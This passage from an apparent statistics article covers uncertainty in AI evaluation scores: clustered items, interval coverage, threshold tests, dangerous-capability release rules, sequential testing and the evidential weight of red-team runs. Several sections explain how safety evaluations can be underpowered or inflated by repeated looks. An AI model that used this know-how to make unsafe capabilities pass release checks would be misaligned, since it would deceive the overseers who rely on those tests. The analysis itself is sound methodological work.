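where Σ adds up the clusters. In the example, s − s̄ is 0.15 for a right answer and −0.85 for a wrong one. Each of the 17 good passages sums to 0.75 and each of the three bad ones to −4.25. Squaring and adding gives 63.75, and the standard error is √63.75/100, or 8.0 points. The usual formula gives 3.6. Eight points is exactly the standard error of a score of 17 out of 20, and if the analyst treats each passage as one item, the exceedance probability for an 80% threshold falls from 0.88 to 0.63.

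Most clusters are less extreme. The *intra-cluster correlation*, ρ, is 0 when items in a cluster are no more alike than any others and 1 when they always share a result. With m items in each cluster, the effective number of items is

n/(1 + (m − 1)ρ)

The denominator is the *design effect*. *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (2026) gives an example with 25 prompts per template and a correlation of only 0.1 between prompts from the same template. The design effect is then 3.4, so the prompts are equivalent to 29% as many independent ones. Writing more prompts from the same templates soon adds little, because a cluster of any size is worth at most 1/ρ independent items, which is ten here. The paper warns that putting the effective number into a binomial formula is only an approximation, and favors a beta-binomial model that includes the correlation directly.

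Miller computed both kinds of standard error for Anthropic models on three public tests. DROP and RACE-H include several questions about each passage, and MGSM has 250 mathematics problems, each in ten languages. The last column is calculated from the ratio of the two errors.

| Test | Items | Clusters | Usual SE | Clustered SE | Effective number of items |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DROP | 9,622 | 588 | 0.44 | 1.34 | about 1,000 |
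| RACE-H | 3,498 | 1,045 | 0.46 | 0.51 | about 2,900 |
| MGSM | 2,500 | 250 | 0.86 | 1.62 | about 700 |

DROP has nearly three times as many questions as RACE-H but provides only about a third as much information about generalized accuracy. The loss is larger when software writes many questions from one source. *DiagnosticIQ* (2026), a test of advice on industrial maintenance, has about 45 questions for each underlying rule, and results on questions from the same rule have a correlation of about 0.90. The full set therefore provides only as much information as about 130 independent questions. For a model with 75% accuracy, correcting for this correlation widens the 95% interval from ±1.2 points to ±7.5, and the three leading models can no longer be told apart.

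Clusters of items that share a passage or rule affect the probability only when the claim extends to new passages or rules. Clustering makes no difference to a claim about benchmark accuracy, because a repeat of the benchmark would use the same passages and rules.

Resampling whole clusters works well only when there are many of them. *How Many Sources, Not Just How Many Problems* (2026) points out that clustered standard errors and those from the cluster bootstrap are both too small when there are few clusters, and that some benchmarks rely on two to ten sources. Standard errors that are too small lower coverage. If each category of question has only one source, the results contain no information about how sources differ, and no method can recover it.

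Sometimes nobody has recorded which items belong together. *Correcting Prompt Dependence in LLM Benchmarks* (2025) infers the clusters from the similarity of the prompts' *embeddings*, lists of numbers that represent their meaning, and uses the number of clusters as the effective number of items. This estimate is right for equal-sized clusters with a correlation of 1, but it is otherwise cautious. MGSM, for example, has 250 clusters but an effective number of about 700 items.

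#### Nine sentences and 17,942 rows

KinyaMed, the project for sorting patients' messages in Kinyarwanda, is an extreme case. Bayizere's test set has 17,942 rows, but software produced them all from nine sentences by adding greetings, time expressions and closing lines. One sentence accounts for 8,975 rows, just over half. An analyst who treated the rows as independent would calculate a standard error of 0.27 points for a score of 85%.

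All the rows built on a sentence have the same symptoms and the same correct label, so a model that gets one right will probably get most of the others right. Bayizere has not measured this correlation. If it is close to 1, the rows count as no more than nine independent items, and fewer still because some sentences have more rows than others. With perfect correlation, the effective number of items is 1/Σw², where w is each sentence's share of the rows. This number is at most 3.6 here because one sentence accounts for half the rows.

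Even if each sentence had equal weight, the test could not show that a model's overall accuracy exceeds the project's threshold of 82%. A model that got all nine sentences right would have an exact 95% lower bound of 72%.

Resampling rows would show how the score might change if the same nine sentences had different greetings and closing lines, which Bayizere calls "a quantity nobody wants to know". Resampling sentences addresses the right question, but with only nine sentences the answer is very unstable because about 35% of resamples leave out the dominant one. The project's software counts the distinct sentences behind each result before it reports anything. On this test set, it blocked 38 cells of the results table and produced no metric.

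Counting sentences can also be too strict. Bayizere gives two exceptions. The added text might change the grammar or content of a message enough to make it a new test of the model, or the task might depend on the wording itself, as identifying an author does.

### The average, the cut-off and the worst prompt

A threshold can apply to different summaries of the same set of items. *Bayesian Evaluation of Large Language Model Behavior* (Longjohn, Wu and colleagues, 2025) and its extended version (Kher and colleagues) combine posteriors for a fixed set of prompts into the number of prompts above a cut-off, the average pass rate, and the pass rate of the worst prompt.

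The summaries can support different decisions. On 27 web-search questions from GAIA, a test of AI assistants, the agent's average pass rate was about 54%. Its pass rate was probably above 90% on only six questions, and it failed at least one almost every time. The agent might meet a 50% threshold for average accuracy, but a user who needs dependable answers could rely on it for fewer than a quarter of the questions.

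On JailbreakBench, which checks whether a model refuses harmful requests, the model refused most prompts more than 95% of the time. But there was a 0.9 probability that it refused at least one prompt less than 2% of the time, and an attacker who finds such a prompt can exploit it however often the model refuses the others. The worst case was reassuring on ALFWorld, a set of simulated household tasks. There was a 0.9 probability that the model succeeded in at least 3% of attempts on even the hardest of 15 tasks. At that rate, 100 independent attempts would have a 95% chance of including at least one success.

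The extended paper also argues that single runs overstate reliability, because one run on GAIA passed 17 questions while only six had a pass rate above 90%. Those two counts don't show overstatement. If every question had a pass rate of 63%, one run would typically pass 17 of the 27, and none would have a pass rate above 90%. It is better to compare the single run's 63% with the average of 54% across the repeated runs. On 27 fixed questions, chance alone could produce a gap of that size. The gap may also partly reflect different settings, because the model always chose the most probable next word in the single run but not in the repeated runs.

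Estimates for the worst prompt need particular care because they are sensitive to the prior. Suppose a model passes all 15 runs on each of 100 prompts. With an independent flat prior on each prompt's pass rate, the posterior median for the lowest pass rate is about 73%, even though no run failed. This effect shrinks with more runs per prompt and grows with more prompts.

The unit of counting can also change the result. *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* discusses a system card whose evaluators collected 1,640 responses, five per prompt, but reported the number of prompts affected. Users receive responses, and the card doesn't include enough information to work out the rate per response. The two rates can differ widely. If 1% of responses fail independently, and a prompt counts as failed when any of its five responses fails, about 5% of prompts will fail.

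Longjohn and colleagues' probabilities cover new outputs for the same prompts. A result for the worst of 100 known prompts therefore doesn't extend to the worst prompt an attacker could write, because that would require a claim about a much wider population of prompts.

### What no formula covers

All these calculations assume that the test items resemble the intended use, that the model hasn't seen them before, and that the grading is correct. If any of these assumptions is false, the score is biased, and adding items narrows the interval without reducing the bias.

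Generalized accuracy covers only items like those in the test. Hardy and colleagues note that even if a result from their analysis carries over to new benchmark-like tasks, it may not carry over to real use. Bayizere's first attempt at KinyaMed had a million rows based on machine translation. When a Kinyarwanda speaker read some of them, the sentences were grammatical but not what a patient would say. A model's accuracy on such sentences could be known to a tenth of a point and still be of little use to a clinic.

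*Contamination* occurs when a model's training data includes test items. Suppose a model has an accuracy of 75% on new items but has memorised the answers to 20% of the test. Its expected score is 20% + 80% × 75%, or 80%, so it reaches an 80% threshold about half the time, however long the test is. Evaluators can reduce the risk by using recent items, as Zhou and colleagues did, or by keeping items secret. In July 2026 NIST launched a testing programme that uses data developers can't access, according to PYMNTS's *NIST Launches AI Model Evaluation Program to Benchmark Performance*.

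Grading errors can be much larger than sampling errors. Karmakar and Chatterjee asked five models to reason step by step through multiple-choice science questions, and their scoring program looked for the answer letter at the start of the response or of its last line. This gave an average accuracy of 14%, below the 25% expected from guessing. A second program, which searched the same responses for a stated answer, gave 76%. A third method, which made the models pick a letter after their own reasoning, gave 81%. With 500 questions per model, the standard error of each score was only about two points, but switching from the second method to the third would move the average from below an 80% threshold to above it.

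Smaller errors do harm near a threshold too. If a grader accepts 95% of right answers and 10% of wrong ones, a model with a true accuracy of 80% has an expected score of

0.95 × 80% + 0.10 × 20% = 78%

An evaluator can use both rates to reverse the calculation, but has to estimate them by checking a sample of the grades by hand, which adds uncertainty.

When the grader is itself a language model, asking it again is a poor substitute for that check. *Quantifying and Correcting Measurement Error in LLM-Generated Classifications* (2025) collected ten ratings of each answer from the same model. The ratings were so correlated that the ten gave only as much information as 1.07 to 1.81 independent ratings. Using different graders provides more information, though it can't remove a mistake they all make. In Messing's study of 141 safety items, disagreement among three grading models about particular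 items made up 44% of the total variance, compared with 4% for prompt wording, and using only one grader would have roughly doubled the variance of the result.

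## How often the stated confidence is right on small test sets

The table sets the three views side by side for a threshold of 80%.

| Score | One minus the exact p-value | Exceedance probability, flat prior | Bootstrap share above 80% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 17/20 | 0.59 | 0.63 | 0.65 |
| 85/100 | 0.87 | 0.88 | 0.89 |
| 807/1,000 | 0.69 | 0.70 | 0.70 |

Scores of 17 out of 20 and 807 out of 1,000 are both roughly 0.55 standard errors above the threshold, but the gap between the methods shrinks from six percentage points on the shorter test to less than one on the longer test. The methods differ mainly in how they count single scores, and any single score is unlikely on a long test. The binomial distribution also becomes less skewed as the test gets longer, and all three figures approach the same area under a normal curve.

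### Simulated tests with known answers

Nobody can check a figure of 0.63 against one real model, because the model's true accuracy is unknown. In a simulation, the researcher sets the true accuracy, generates many tests, and counts how often each method's interval contains that accuracy.

Bowyer and colleagues drew 100 true accuracies from a uniform distribution between 0 and 1. For each one, they generated 200 tests at each of four sizes (3, 10, 30 and 100 items), for 80,000 tests in total. At 100 confidence levels from 80% to 99.5%, they compared the normal interval (the usual error bars), the percentile bootstrap with 10,000 resamples, the Wilson and Clopper–Pearson intervals, and the credible interval from a flat prior. They repeated the experiment with five random seeds.

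The normal and bootstrap intervals contained the true accuracy less often than their stated levels. Even with 100 items, the 95% normal interval contained it 92.5% of the time. Coverage of the Wilson and flat-prior intervals stayed close to the stated levels at every test set size, while Clopper–Pearson intervals were wider than necessary and contained the true accuracy more often than stated. Bowyer and colleagues recommend Wilson or Bayesian intervals.

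Perfect and zero scores cause most of the shortfall at 100 items. When true accuracy is uniformly distributed, every score from 0 to n is equally likely, so a fraction 2/(n + 1) of tests have all items right or all wrong. That is half of the 3-item tests, 18% of the 10-item tests and 2% of the 100-item tests. On these tests, the normal and bootstrap intervals have zero width and always miss the true accuracy.

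The same thing happens on real tests. Bowyer and colleagues computed intervals for a 20-item tool-use test from the software company LangChain, in which an agent spells out strings using 26 tools, one per letter. Some normal intervals collapsed to a point, and others ran outside the range from 0 to 100%. Even a score of 17 out of 20 gives an interval from 69.4% to 100.6%. Running past 100% doesn't reduce coverage, because no accuracy lies above 100%, but collapsing to a point does.

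How far normal intervals fall short of their stated confidence depends on how many models score near 0% or 100%. Arawjo (2026), in *How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results*, drew small tests from real benchmark results and treated the score on the full benchmark as the truth. Normal intervals contained that score 84.9% of the time with 15 items and 94.9% with 100, by which point the shortfall had almost disappeared. *Computer Use at the Edge of the Statistical Precipice* (2026) simulates agents whose success rates are heavily bimodal. With three runs per task configuration, normal intervals contained the true rate only 25% of the time, while Wilson intervals did so about 95% of the time.

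### When the prior matches the simulation

The main experiment favours the Bayesian method because the uniform distribution that generated the accuracies is also the prior in the analysis. Among simulated tests with a given score, the true accuracies follow the posterior exactly. A 95% credible interval must therefore contain the true accuracy 95% of the time on average, at any test size. This result shows that the code works but is not evidence about models whose accuracies follow some other distribution. The Wilson interval's good coverage is more informative because the method uses no prior.

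Bowyer and colleagues tested what happens when the prior does not match the distribution of true accuracies. They kept the flat prior in the analysis but drew the true accuracies from Beta(10, 10), Beta(100, 20) and Beta(20, 100), which centre on 50%, 83% and 17% respectively. The credible intervals became too wide, but this problem faded fairly quickly with more items. They saw much the same behaviour when they fixed the true accuracy at 50%, 80% and 95%, with 3,000 simulated tests for each. Across these experiments, the credible intervals generally contained the true accuracy at least as often as the normal interval did.

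They agree that normal intervals are good enough when the assumptions hold, but say that nobody can easily tell in advance how many items make a test "large enough". The better methods are as easy to apply and do no worse on long tests. In a supporting example from Brown and colleagues, the success rate is 0.5%, which is equivalent to an accuracy of 99.5%, and the 95% normal interval has a coverage of 94.5% with 591 items but 79.2% with 592. When the model makes one mistake, the extra item narrows the interval just enough to exclude the true accuracy. For a model with 60% accuracy, a few hundred items are plenty.

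### Clusters and F-scores

For clustered items, Bowyer and colleagues gave each cluster its own accuracy, drawn from Beta(dθ, d(1 − θ)). A small d makes accuracy vary widely between clusters. Only a Bayesian model that included the clusters reached its stated coverage at all test sizes. Clustered standard errors fell short on small tests, and so did every method that ignored the clusters.

This comparison, too, gave the Bayesian model an advantage, because the experimenters drew d from the distribution that the analysis assumed, even when they changed the distribution of θ. That distribution of d also implies strong clustering, with an average correlation of about 0.6 between items in the same cluster.

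Bowyer and colleagues knew of no readily available frequentist method made for clustered data, but *Estimating Uncertainty in Classifier Performance with Applications to Large Language Models* (Anglin, 2026) tests one. The method reduces the effective number of items further to account for having few clusters, then uses the result in the Wilson formula or the similar Agresti–Coull formula. In simulations with 5 to 50 people writing about 3 or 30 texts each, the intervals from both versions contained the true value about 95% of the time. The correlation within a person's texts was only about 0.1, so the method still needs to be tested on data as strongly clustered as the other study's.

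For F1, which combines precision and recall, Bowyer and colleagues put a flat prior on the shares of true positives, false positives, false negatives and true negatives. The resulting intervals contained the true F1 about as often as they should, while bootstrap intervals contained it too rarely. Their simulation again drew the true values from the prior, but Anglin found the same weakness in the bootstrap at fixed values of precision and recall. When 10% of texts belonged to the target class, bootstrap coverage rarely reached 90% with 30 to 100 texts and was often below 95% with 100 to 300. Adding one imaginary text to each of the four categories before resampling brought coverage to about 95% almost everywhere. The flat prior also adds one imaginary observation to each category.

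### Average and worst-case coverage

Coverage at a single true accuracy θ is the total probability of the scores whose intervals contain θ. It jumps up or down as θ enters or leaves particular intervals. Bowyer and colleagues average over these jumps in their main results. A method can average 95% coverage and still fall far below that for a model at one particular accuracy.

The stronger promise is coverage of at least 95% at every θ. Agresti and Min (2001), in *On Small-Sample Confidence Intervals for Parameters in Discrete Distributions*, give this as the traditional definition of a confidence interval. Of the methods compared here, only Clopper–Pearson keeps it. Arawjo simulated 12 fixed accuracies from 2% to 98% on tests of up to 100 items, with these results for 95% intervals:

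| Method | Average coverage | Worst coverage | Average width |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clopper–Pearson | 97.6% | 95.0% | 23.0 points |
| Wilson | 95.3% | 90.8% | 20.9 points |
| Credible, flat prior | 94.9% | 81.0% | 20.9 points |
| Normal | 82.6% | 16.6% | 18.2 points |
| Bootstrap | 82.5% | 16.6% | 18.3 points |

The guarantee makes the interval about 10% wider than Wilson's. On a 10-item test, the flat-prior interval contains a true accuracy of 98% only 82% of the time, although its coverage averages 95% over all accuracies. A model with 98% accuracy gets all ten items right 82% of the time, and the interval then contains 98%. If the model makes one mistake, the interval runs from 58.7% to 97.7%, just below the true accuracy.

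Statisticians disagree about what coverage a 95% interval should have. Brown and colleagues want it close to 95%, and count both too much and too little as faults. In a comment published with their paper, George Casella objects that "when you say 95% you should mean 95%". Chris Corcoran and Cyrus Mehta add that too much coverage is better than too little. Average coverage is a reasonable criterion for someone who will report on many models of widely varying accuracy. It is a poor basis for a safety threshold, because most of the models that need careful testing are near the threshold, and we can learn little about coverage there from an average over the whole scale.

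Gillibert, Bénichou and Falissard (2021), in *Two-sided confidence interval of a binomial proportion*, average coverage over a narrow range of true values around each point. On this measure they prefer a version of Clopper–Pearson that counts only half the probability of the observed score. But they say the full Clopper–Pearson interval may be better for comparing an observed proportion with a fixed theoretical one under controlled conditions, which is close to what a threshold test does.

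### What coverage leaves out about a threshold

Intervals that miss the true accuracy on either side lower coverage, but only those that lie entirely above it can cause a false pass. The table gives the exact probabilities for a model with a true accuracy of 80% on a 20-item test, using two-sided 95% intervals.

| Method | Contains 80% | Entirely above 80% | Entirely below 80% |
|---|---|---|---|
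| Normal | 92.1% | 6.9% | 1.0% |
| Wilson | 95.6% | 1.2% | 3.2% |
| Credible, flat prior | 95.6% | 1.2% | 3.2% |
| Clopper–Pearson | 97.8% | 1.2% | 1.0% |

The normal interval's coverage is only three points too low, but nearly all of its errors are false passes. Their rate is almost three times the 2.5% a reader would expect on that side. The Wilson interval's errors are mostly in the other direction here. For a model with 20% accuracy, the two columns of errors would swap. Gillibert and colleagues warn that when a 95% interval's errors are unbalanced, the risk on one side can be anything from 0 to 5%. The Clopper–Pearson interval limits the risk on each side to 2.5%.

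Some intervals shorter than Clopper–Pearson still guarantee 95% coverage, and Corcoran and Mehta recommend two of them. They are shorter because they let the error on one side exceed 2.5%, which makes them less suitable for a threshold claim. The exact one-sided 95% lower bound can't be raised without losing its guarantee. If an analyst raised the bound for a score of k, a model with an accuracy just under the raised bound would score k or more over 5% of the time, and each time its bound would be too high.

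To compare the methods, suppose a model passes whenever a method's figure for the claim that its accuracy exceeds the threshold is at least 0.95. On 20 items, the flat prior and the exact test both require a perfect score. The bootstrap also accepts 19 out of 20, which raises the false-pass rate for a model with a true accuracy of exactly 80% from 1.2% to 6.9%. On 100 items, all three methods require at least 87 correct answers.

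Malay Ghosh, in another comment on Brown and colleagues' paper, gives a reason for Bayesians to use the Jeffreys prior here. As tests get longer, its one-sided bounds approach their stated coverage faster than those from any other prior. But this is a large-sample result. With the Jeffreys prior, 19 right answers on a 20-item test give an exceedance probability of 0.97, which leads to the same false passes as the bootstrap.

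### A study that would settle it

The simulations so far mostly measure intervals. A study of threshold claims would need to measure the false-pass rate at each true accuracy up to the threshold, as well as *calibration*. If a method is calibrated, the model's accuracy exceeds the threshold in about 90% of the tests for which the method reports a probability of about 0.9.

Researchers could run such a study on benchmarks with thousands of items, where they know each model's accuracy almost exactly. They would draw many small tests from each benchmark, keeping clusters together, and calculate all three figures for thresholds close to the models' accuracies. They would have to repeat the study for different groups of models, because calibration depends on which models are tested. The table shows how strong this dependence is, using Bowyer and colleagues' distributions. It gives the share of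 models with a given score that are truly above 80%.

| Score | Uniform accuracies | Centred on 50%, Beta(10, 10) | Centred on 83%, Beta(100, 20) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 17/20 | 0.63 | 0.04 | 0.87 |
| 85/100 | 0.88 | 0.43 | 0.94 |
| 850/1,000 | >0.999 | >0.999 | >0.999 |

An analyst with a flat prior would report the first column for all three groups. When a model answers 17 of 20 items correctly, the reported probability is 59 points too high for the second group and 24 points too low for the third, even though the flat-prior intervals contain the true accuracy more than 95% of the time in both. The six-point gap between the three views is small by comparison. No study could therefore find one method that is calibrated for every group of models, but a study could measure how large the errors are for the models that developers actually test and how many items make those errors negligible.

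## Showing that a dangerous capability is below a threshold

When a test measures a dangerous capability, a low score is reassuring, and the developer wants to claim that the model is below the threshold. A safety policy must set the burden of proof. One kind of policy lets a developer release a model unless tests show that it is above the threshold. A stricter kind allows release only after tests show that it is below. If the tests show neither, the developer can release the model under the first kind of policy but not under the second.

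On a short test, that can be most of the likely results. Suppose that the threshold is a 20% success rate on a set of dangerous tasks, and that the tester runs exact binomial tests at the 5% level in both directions:

| Tasks | Successes that show the model is below 20% | Successes that show neither | Successes that show the model is above 20% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | No possible score | 0 to 4 | 5 or more |
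| 100 | 0 to 13 | 14 to 27 | 28 or more |
| 1,000 | 0 to 178 | 179 to 221 | 222 or more |

Even a score of zero on 10 tasks doesn't show that the model's accuracy is below 20%, because a model with exactly 20% accuracy fails all 10 tasks 11% of the time. Two successes out of 10 would permit release under the first policy but not under the second.

The first policy also rewards small tests. A model that succeeds on 40% of such tasks, twice the threshold, has a 63% chance of scoring four or less out of 10, but only a 0.5% chance of scoring 27 or less out of 100. Under the second policy, a developer with an inconclusive test has a reason to run more tasks. Under Anthropic's rule for its pair of virology tasks, scores in a middle band lead to more evaluation, so an unclear result is not treated as a pass.

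A release policy based on posterior probabilities still has to specify whether the evidence must show that the capability is below the threshold or only fail to show that it is above. Suppose the threshold is 20% and a model succeeds on two of 10 attempts. With a flat prior, the probability that its true rate is above the threshold is 62%, and the probability that it is below is 38%. The model would pass a rule that requires the probability of being above to be less than 95%, but fail one that requires a 95% probability of being below.

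Bukkapatnam and Karuturi adopt the stricter burden of proof in their 2026 workshop paper, *When Can We Conclude a Dangerous Capability is Absent?* They argue that current practice readily shows that a model can do something but rarely gives rigorous evidence that it can't do it at rates that matter for policy. Their one-sided test is the exact binomial test in the other direction. They presume that the model's true rate is at or above the threshold until P(X ≤ k | θ = t) is small enough.

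### When the model never succeeds

A model with a true rate of θ fails every one of n independent trials with probability (1 − θ)ⁿ. The upper bound U is the rate at which such a clean result would have probability α:

(1 − U)ⁿ = α, so U = 1 − α^(1/n)

For 95% confidence, α is 0.05. The natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3, and ln(1 − U) is close to −U when U is small, so U is about 3/n. Statisticians call this the *rule of three*. After 100 clean trials, the rule gives 3% and the exact bound is 2.95%. The rule is less accurate after only 20 clean trials, when it gives 15% and the exact bound is 13.9%.

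To show that a rate is below 1%, the tester needs 0.99ⁿ to be at most 0.05. That requires n ≥ ln 0.05/ln 0.99 = 298.1, or 299 clean trials.

*Refuse, Decompose, Refresh* (2026) uses this bound to check how often an AI evaluation procedure gives a false positive. None of the 20 components in a control group produced one, which puts the upper bound on the rate at 13.9%. This is below the 20% tolerance the researchers set in advance, so they count the procedure as safe on this point. They add that the procedure may still give false positives, and that the result doesn't cover new kinds of component.

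The three views differ more here than in the middle of the scale. The bootstrap gives a bound of zero after any clean run, however short. A Bayesian with a flat prior needs 298 trials to reach a 95% probability that the rate is below 1%, one fewer than the exact test requires. With the Jeffreys prior, about 191 are enough, so a developer could shorten the test by about a third by switching default priors.

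### Allowing for an occasional success

Many models that are well below the threshold will fail a rule that allows no successes. The table gives the chance of passing under three rules for a threshold of 1%. Under each rule, a model at or above the threshold has at most a 5% chance of passing.

| Trials | Successes allowed | True rate 1% | True rate 0.5% | True rate 0.1% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 299 | 0 | 0.050 | 0.22 | 0.74 |
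| 473 | 1 | 0.050 | 0.32 | 0.92 |
| 628 | 2 | 0.050 | 0.39 | 0.97 |

A model with a true rate of 0.1%, a tenth of the threshold, still fails the shortest test about a quarter of the time. A developer who expects a rate around 0.1% should plan for at least 473 trials.

Bukkapatnam and Karuturi derive power curves of this kind and apply them to published evaluations. They find that several widely cited evaluations reporting that a capability is absent are underpowered at the thresholds implied by the accompanying policy claims. With fewer than 299 independent trials, no result can show at the 5% level that a rate is below 1%. Fifty trials without a success show only that it is below 5.8%.

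### Checking the results along the way

Suppose a tester plans 299 trials, allowing no successes, and sees one. The tester could run 174 more and allow one success in total, then extend the test to 628 trials and allow two if a second success appears. Each of these three rules has a 5% false-pass rate if the tester commits to it in advance. But a model with a true success rate of exactly 1% has a 9.3% chance of passing at one of the three stages, and it would be certain to pass eventually if the tester kept extending the test in this way. *Towards more efficient quantitative safety validation of residual risk* (2025), on automated driving, describes the same practice of prolonging a test that hasn't reached the planned result. Ordinary p-values and confidence intervals lose their guarantees when the results influence when the tester stops, as *Bayes, E-values and Testing* (2026) points out.

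The posterior after two successes in 628 trials is the same whether or not the tester planned to stop there, but this doesn't protect against false passes. If a tester with a flat prior checks after every trial and passes the model once the probability that its success rate is below 1% reaches 0.95, the model can pass at 298 trials with no successes, 472 with one or 627 with two. These points are almost the same as in the table, so a model with a success rate of exactly 1% passes about 9% of the time here too. The approval rule for landing controllers has the same weakness.

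Bayesians often make a similar claim for the *Bayes factor*, the ratio of the data's probability under one hypothesis to its probability under another. *Claims, Designs, and Guarantees* (2026), a review of a decade of statistical reform, reports that Bayes factors are unaffected by stopping rules only under specific conditions on the prior and the hypotheses. In the talk *Are Controversies in Statistics Relevant for Responsible AI/ML?* (2025), the philosopher Deborah Mayo argues that people who audit AI methods already think like error statisticians, who judge a method by how often it would mislead them. On that view, auditors should care about the 9% even if the posterior is correct.

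#### A test designed for repeated looks

Abraham Wald's *sequential probability ratio test*, from the 1940s, lets the tester check after every trial. The tester picks two rates, here the threshold of 1% and a clearly acceptable rate of 0.1%, and tracks how much better the lower rate explains the results:

ratio = (0.001/0.01)ˢ × (0.999/0.99)ⁿ⁻ˢ

where s is the number of successes in n trials. The ratio starts at 1. Each clean trial raises it by about 0.9%, and each success divides it by ten. Suppose that the tester passes the model when the ratio reaches 20 and stops without passing it when the ratio falls to 0.2.

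The upper limit comes from a betting argument. *Claims, Designs, and Guarantees* describes this kind of ratio, an *e-value*, as the winnings of a gambler who bets against a hypothesis in a game that is fair if the hypothesis is true. By Ville's inequality, a gambler in a fair game has at most a 1/c chance of ever multiplying the stake by c. If the model's accuracy is 1% or above, the ratio therefore has at most a 5% chance of ever reaching 20, however often the tester looks. *Anytime-valid testing with e-values and confirmatory adaptive designs* (2026) shows that a test with only this upper limit is Wald's test without the lower limit.

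In this example, a model with a true success rate of exactly 1% passes 4.4% of the time. A model with a rate of 0.1% passes 89% of the time, and the test takes about 365 trials on average, compared with 473 for the fixed test with similar power. A model that never succeeds passes after 332 trials, which is 30% fewer than 473 but 33 more than the 299 needed by the fixed test that allows no successes. Bukkapatnam and Karuturi report that their sequential test uses up to 40% fewer trials on average when the capability is absent.

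*Target-Oriented Statistical Compression* (2026) gives Wald's formulas for the limits, β/(1 − α) and (1 − β)/α, where β is the acceptable chance of failing a model at the lower rate. With α at 5% and β at 20%, the upper limit is 16, and a model at 1% passes 5.5% of the time, slightly more than the intended 5%. According to the driving paper, a tester who wants to limit false passes has to place both rates on the safe side of the acceptable threshold, because putting the threshold halfway between them would pass too many systems that fall just short.

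### Several capabilities at once

Developers usually test for more than one dangerous capability. If ten capabilities are all exactly at their thresholds and the tester tests each one independently at the 5% level, there is a 40% chance that at least one test wrongly shows a capability to be below its threshold.

Bukkapatnam and Karuturi cover two corrections for multiple tests. Bonferroni's correction divides α by the number of tests, m. With ten tests, it raises the number of clean trials needed for a 1% threshold from 299 to 528. Simes's correction sorts the p-values and compares the smallest with α/m, the next with 2α/m, and so on, so it is never stricter than Bonferroni's. In its basic form, it shows only that at least one capability is below its threshold, and the tester needs an extension to identify which.

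A developer doesn't need a correction if it claims only that all ten capabilities are below their thresholds, and makes that claim only when every test passes. If one capability is above its threshold, the developer can make this false claim only if that capability's test passes, which happens at most 5% of the time. But it is hard for a safe model to pass every test. A model with a true rate of 0.1% on all ten capabilities would pass all ten 299-trial tests only about 5% of the time.

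*Evaluating Human-AI Safety* (Vaccaro, Song et al., 2026) recommends lenient corrections for multiple comparisons because strict ones, such as Bonferroni's, can hide real risks. This differs from the advice above because the paper's studies start from a different hypothesis. Their starting assumption is that a model adds no danger, so a strict correction makes danger harder to detect. A strict correction is the cautious choice when the starting assumption is that the capability is present, because it then makes safety harder to claim.

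### How much a clean result should change a belief

An upper bound describes which rates are compatible with a clean result. In *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, Bandana Kaur asks how far such a result should move someone's opinion. A red team tries to provoke harmful outputs from a model before release. Kaur compares an elevated harm rate h with an acceptable rate of half that, and calculates how likely n clean results are under each:

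Λ = [(1 − h)/(1 − h/2)]ⁿ

Multiplying the prior odds that the rate is elevated by this *likelihood ratio* gives the new odds. Kaur's main example has 520 prompts, the size of AdvBench, a widely used set of harmful requests. For a harm rate of 1%, Λ is 0.073, so a prior probability of 50% that the rate is elevated falls to 7%. For a harm rate of 0.1%, Λ is 0.77, and the probability falls only to 44%.

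Kaur also compares a clean run with a single harmful output. With 520 prompts, the clean run is stronger evidence when the elevated rate, h, is above about 0.13%, and is 1.4 times as strong at 1%. This supports clean runs less than it seems to, because at an elevated rate of 1% a run would produce about five harmful outputs on average, so a run with only one also favors the acceptable rate. At 0.1%, the two results favor different rates, and the single harmful output is the stronger evidence.

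#### Costs and prior odds

How small Λ has to be depends on the decision. If releasing an unsafe model costs L times as much as an unnecessary delay, and O is the prior odds that the rate is elevated, release is the better choice when

Λ ≤ 1/(L × O)

Call the right-hand side τ (tau). The number of clean prompts needed is then

n ≥ ln τ/ln[(1 − h)/(1 − h/2)]

With L at 100 and even prior odds, τ is 0.01. The test requires 915 clean prompts for a harm rate of 1%, 9,204 for 0.1% and 92,097 for 0.01%. If the prior probability that the rate is elevated is 10%, the test for a 1% harm rate requires 478 clean prompts instead of 915.

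Kaur rearranges the formula to find the lowest harm rate that a benchmark of n prompts can address, which is about −2 ln τ/n. Taking 100,000 independent prompts as the largest feasible benchmark, Kaur finds that a clean result can't even halve the odds of an elevated rate below about 1 in 72,000. For a clean result to cut the odds to a hundredth (τ = 0.01), the rate must be at least about 1 in 11,000. Comparing h with zero instead of with h/2 would only halve these limits. The feasible benchmark size matters more, because the limits are inversely proportional to it.

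#### Eight test suites

Kaur applies the same calculations to eight public suites. Seven of them have at least 299 prompts, so a run with no harmful outputs on any one of those seven would show a harm rate below 1%. None has the 2,995 prompts needed to show a rate below 0.1%. A model with a true harm rate of 0.1% would produce no harmful outputs 59% of the time on AdvBench and 12% of the time on the largest suite, which has 2,100 prompts.

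Comparing two models takes even more prompts. If one model has a harm rate of 1% and the other 0.5%, the suites' power to detect the difference ranges from 15% to 59%. Reaching 80% power would take about 3,700 prompts for each model.

Kaur audits only the size of the suites. She assumes the same harm rates for every suite, although one measures whether models refuse safe requests and another consists of multiple-choice questions. The calculation also treats prompts as independent, although many come from shared templates.

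### Getting more from each trial

A skilled team can find rarer failures without a larger benchmark. Kaur's limit applies to trials that each have a small chance of revealing anything, and the team's whole campaign can reveal much more than one such trial. Suppose a campaign finds harmful behavior in 90% of unsafe models and 10% of acceptable ones. One unsuccessful campaign then gives a likelihood ratio of 0.1/0.9, or 1/9, which is about as much evidence as 4,400 clean prompts provide at a harm rate of 0.1%. If the campaign instead finds harmful behavior in 85% of acceptable models, the ratio is only 0.1/0.15, or 2/3.

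These rates are illustrative, and a laboratory would have to measure its own. Kaur recommends a *positive control*, a reference model known to have the capability, and notes that few laboratories report one. The prompts within a campaign aren't independent trials, because testers choose each prompt in light of the last answer. To get a second independent trial, someone has to start again without knowing what the first team learned.

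#### Estimating rare outputs

Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, reduce the number of samples needed for a given prompt. Their method, *importance sampling*, draws answers from a modified version of the model that produces harmful ones more often, then corrects for the modification:

estimated rate = (1/k) × Σ h(x) × P(x | original)/P(x | modified)

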